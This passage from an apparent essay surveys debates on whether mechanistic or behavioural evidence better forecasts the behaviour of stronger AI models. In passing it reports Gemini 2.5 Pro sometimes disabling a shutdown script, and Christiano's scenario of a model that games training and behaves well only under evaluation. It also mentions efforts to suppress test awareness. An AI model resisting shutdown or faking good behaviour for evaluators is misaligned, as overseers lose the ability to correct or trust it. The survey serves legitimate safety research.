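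One release would not be enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one team's average score is better by 0.03 and that the difference between the teams has a standard deviation of 0.2 from question to question. About 170 independent questions would distinguish this from chance. But questions about the same model tend to go right or wrong together. If the differences have a correlation of 0.1, 170 questions are worth only

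170 / (1 + 169 × 0.1) ≈ 9.5

independent ones, and no number of further questions about that model could raise this above 10. The contest would need about 18 releases. Open-weights developers release enough models to make this possible, though related models would count for less than 18 independent ones.

It is unclear whether anyone has directly compared forecasts based on mechanistic evidence with forecasts based on behavioral evidence. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from smaller models, Pimpale and colleagues forecast benchmark scores from release dates, and Wu and Wei predicted how well probes would work on the next larger model in a family. Each of these studies did part of the comparison, using only one kind of evidence.

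### What should hold in a stronger model

Without such a contest, researchers argue from general principles and from the record so far. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) says that reverse-engineering neurons and circuits is the wrong goal. It compares large networks to other complex systems such as the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking molecules. It adds that because a leading model's weights take up terabytes, any explanation short enough for a person to grasp would leave out rare cases, where safety failures often occur. It also cites disappointing results, such as the Chinchilla study, in which DeepMind researchers needed months to find the components behind one task. Those components explained less when the task's format changed slightly.

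AI Frontiers recommends studying representations spread across many neurons, and quotes the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's advice to work at "the level of most invariances." This implies that findings at that level should carry over better to new models, and comparisons between models partly support it. Algorithms tended to persist across Pythia sizes while individual heads changed roles. But the refusal direction is also a representation of this kind, and the one from Llama's base model barely affected the Instruct model. The argument that terabyte-sized models are too large to understand is also weaker for a forecast about one behavior, since researchers need to understand only the part of the model that produces it. For example, Huang and colleagues predicted errors on indirect objects almost perfectly from a single variable.

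Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, would leave the right level open until the evidence settles it. They set out five principles for moving from an observation to a claim about a mechanism:

1. Treat the choice of neurons, features, circuits or larger patterns as a hypothesis.
2. Check that the model uses the information.
3. Work out what a component does, since an intervention shows only that it matters.
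4. Find out how the components depend on one another.
5. Test which parts of the account hold across training runs, tasks and model sizes, and revise the level of description if necessary.

They take many of their examples from neuroscience. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region immediately disrupts singing, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. Silencing apparently disrupts other circuits too, so it exaggerates the region's role in singing. A researcher who removes an attention head and measures the effect can overestimate the head's role in the same way, and would then apply that mistaken account to the next model.

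Under the fifth principle, the one that bears on forecasts, researchers find out what has stayed the same so far, which is better than assuming that whatever they found first will persist. Those things may still change in the next model, and Hu and colleagues did not test whether following the principles improves predictions.

Google DeepMind's team, by contrast, thinks most findings about current models are not directly useful, because it expects future models to differ in many ways. It values such work mainly for showing which methods succeed. Its main example is Anthropic's attempt to suppress test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it treats as a trial run for later models. Anthropic's later system cards fit the view that methods carry over better than findings.

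The Google DeepMind team also expected probes built from sparse autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, because people could understand the features. The sparse autoencoder probes mostly did not work better. This result doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, who chose their variables because the model used them.

Gao, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the better people understand why a safety method works, the more likely it is to keep working on stronger models, or at least to give warning before it fails. Gao compares this to debugging software, where someone who changes settings until a program runs doesn't know what will break it next. A contest could test this claim by asking each team which of its own forecasts were most likely to fail.

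The evidence for full understanding of models is still thin. Gao reports circuits that explain a simple behavior with about six neurons and attention channels, whereas the GPT-2 circuit for identifying indirect objects needed more than two dozen whole attention heads. But the researchers trained new models to have simple circuits, so the result doesn't show that ordinary models are as easy to understand. A commenter replied that no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind, but granted that many of these research directions are more likely to apply to very different future systems.

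### Where behavior misleads

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, the philosophers Friedman and Duede (2026) object to looking inside models without enough attention to context. They discuss attempts to show that models have beliefs by probing for truth. A probe can't tell whether a model believes a statement or only accepts it for present purposes, as a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent. Beliefs stay much the same across situations and change with evidence, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the evidence and the stakes separately and watch what the model does.

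This matters for forecasting even to people who don't care whether models have beliefs. A probe might show that a coding model represents "the tests have passed" as true. If the model accepts this only to finish a routine job, it may act differently when a failure would have serious consequences, and a forecast based on the probe would miss that. Friedman and Duede therefore want to combine mechanistic tools with demanding behavioral tests in many realistic settings.

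Behavioral tests may mislead because a model may recognize them. Paul Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) takes this worry furthest. Christiano, who runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), estimates a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. If training penalizes bad behavior, a model may learn to avoid the penalty rather than the behavior. A model whose main goal was to be widely used would behave well in every evaluation, so further training would reward it without correcting its goals. Behavioral trends would then look reassuring until the model could act without being stopped.

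ARC proposes instead to find mechanistic explanations automatically, without requiring that people can read them, and to use them to estimate what a model will do in conditions that nobody can sample. ARC conjectures that these estimates could improve faster with added computing power than estimates based on sampling. ARC could estimate how likely an investigation of some incident would be to find something badly wrong, and this estimate should rise when the model starts to misbehave in a way that an investigation could reveal.

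Christiano gives two reasons to expect this to work. The first is that mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising regularity in a computation, and he thinks it very likely that neural networks are no exception. The second is that finding an explanation may take little more effort than training the network did, though he puts the odds of that below even. ARC still can't meet its own standard for even the simplest networks, so its method can't yet predict anything about a language model.

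A commenter doubted that a model's weights contain the facts that determine whether its conduct is acceptable. Following an instruction literally can be helpful or negligent, depending on what people wanted and on circumstances outside the model. This would limit ARC's ability to calculate whether conduct is acceptable, but not its ability to calculate what the model will do.

Christiano and Google DeepMind are closer on extrapolation than their research programs suggest. ARC doesn't expect an explanation of one model to hold for the next. It wants a method it can rerun on each new model, and says it will abandon any method that doesn't scale as well as training. Christiano and Google DeepMind disagree more about how long behavioral evidence will remain useful. Google DeepMind's team no longer thinks that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous than studying its behavior. When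 Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. They added to the prompt that shutdown came first, and the model then always complied. The experiment needed no internal evidence, but it depended on the written reasoning being readable and reflecting what the model was doing.

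### Disputes about research priorities

Other disagreements are about how to choose research projects and wouldn't change anyone's forecast of which mechanisms will reappear in a larger model. Google DeepMind's team wants researchers to choose a concrete task early, try the simplest method first and drop exploratory projects that show no result after about two weeks. It reached this view after spending much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, without learning much about what they were useful for. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that important discoveries rarely come from people who ask in advance what the payoff will be, and imagined Newton or Darwin having to justify their work that way. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements.

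Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, likewise want to judge the field by the decisions and interventions it makes possible. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that interpretability takes more resources than the output-only methods it competes with, so projects survive by outperforming those methods, not by producing understanding. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* responds to the claim that the field is useless with examples such as an image classifier that researchers improved in 2013 after examining how it worked. That improvement was useful, but it doesn't show that mechanisms predict what stronger models will do.

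*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, written in response to both Google DeepMind and Gao, proposes training AI assistants to interpret other models. In one version, an encoder compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder has to predict the model's behavior from this list alone. Developers would have to train such an assistant on the new model's activations, so it couldn't make a forecast before the model exists, but it could compete at the contest's second deadline.

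A contest would give these researchers better information about what each approach can predict, but they would still have to decide how much risk to take. Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time and thinks the work is worth pursuing at those odds. He also thinks developers could push existing methods much further than they have, and calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like his.
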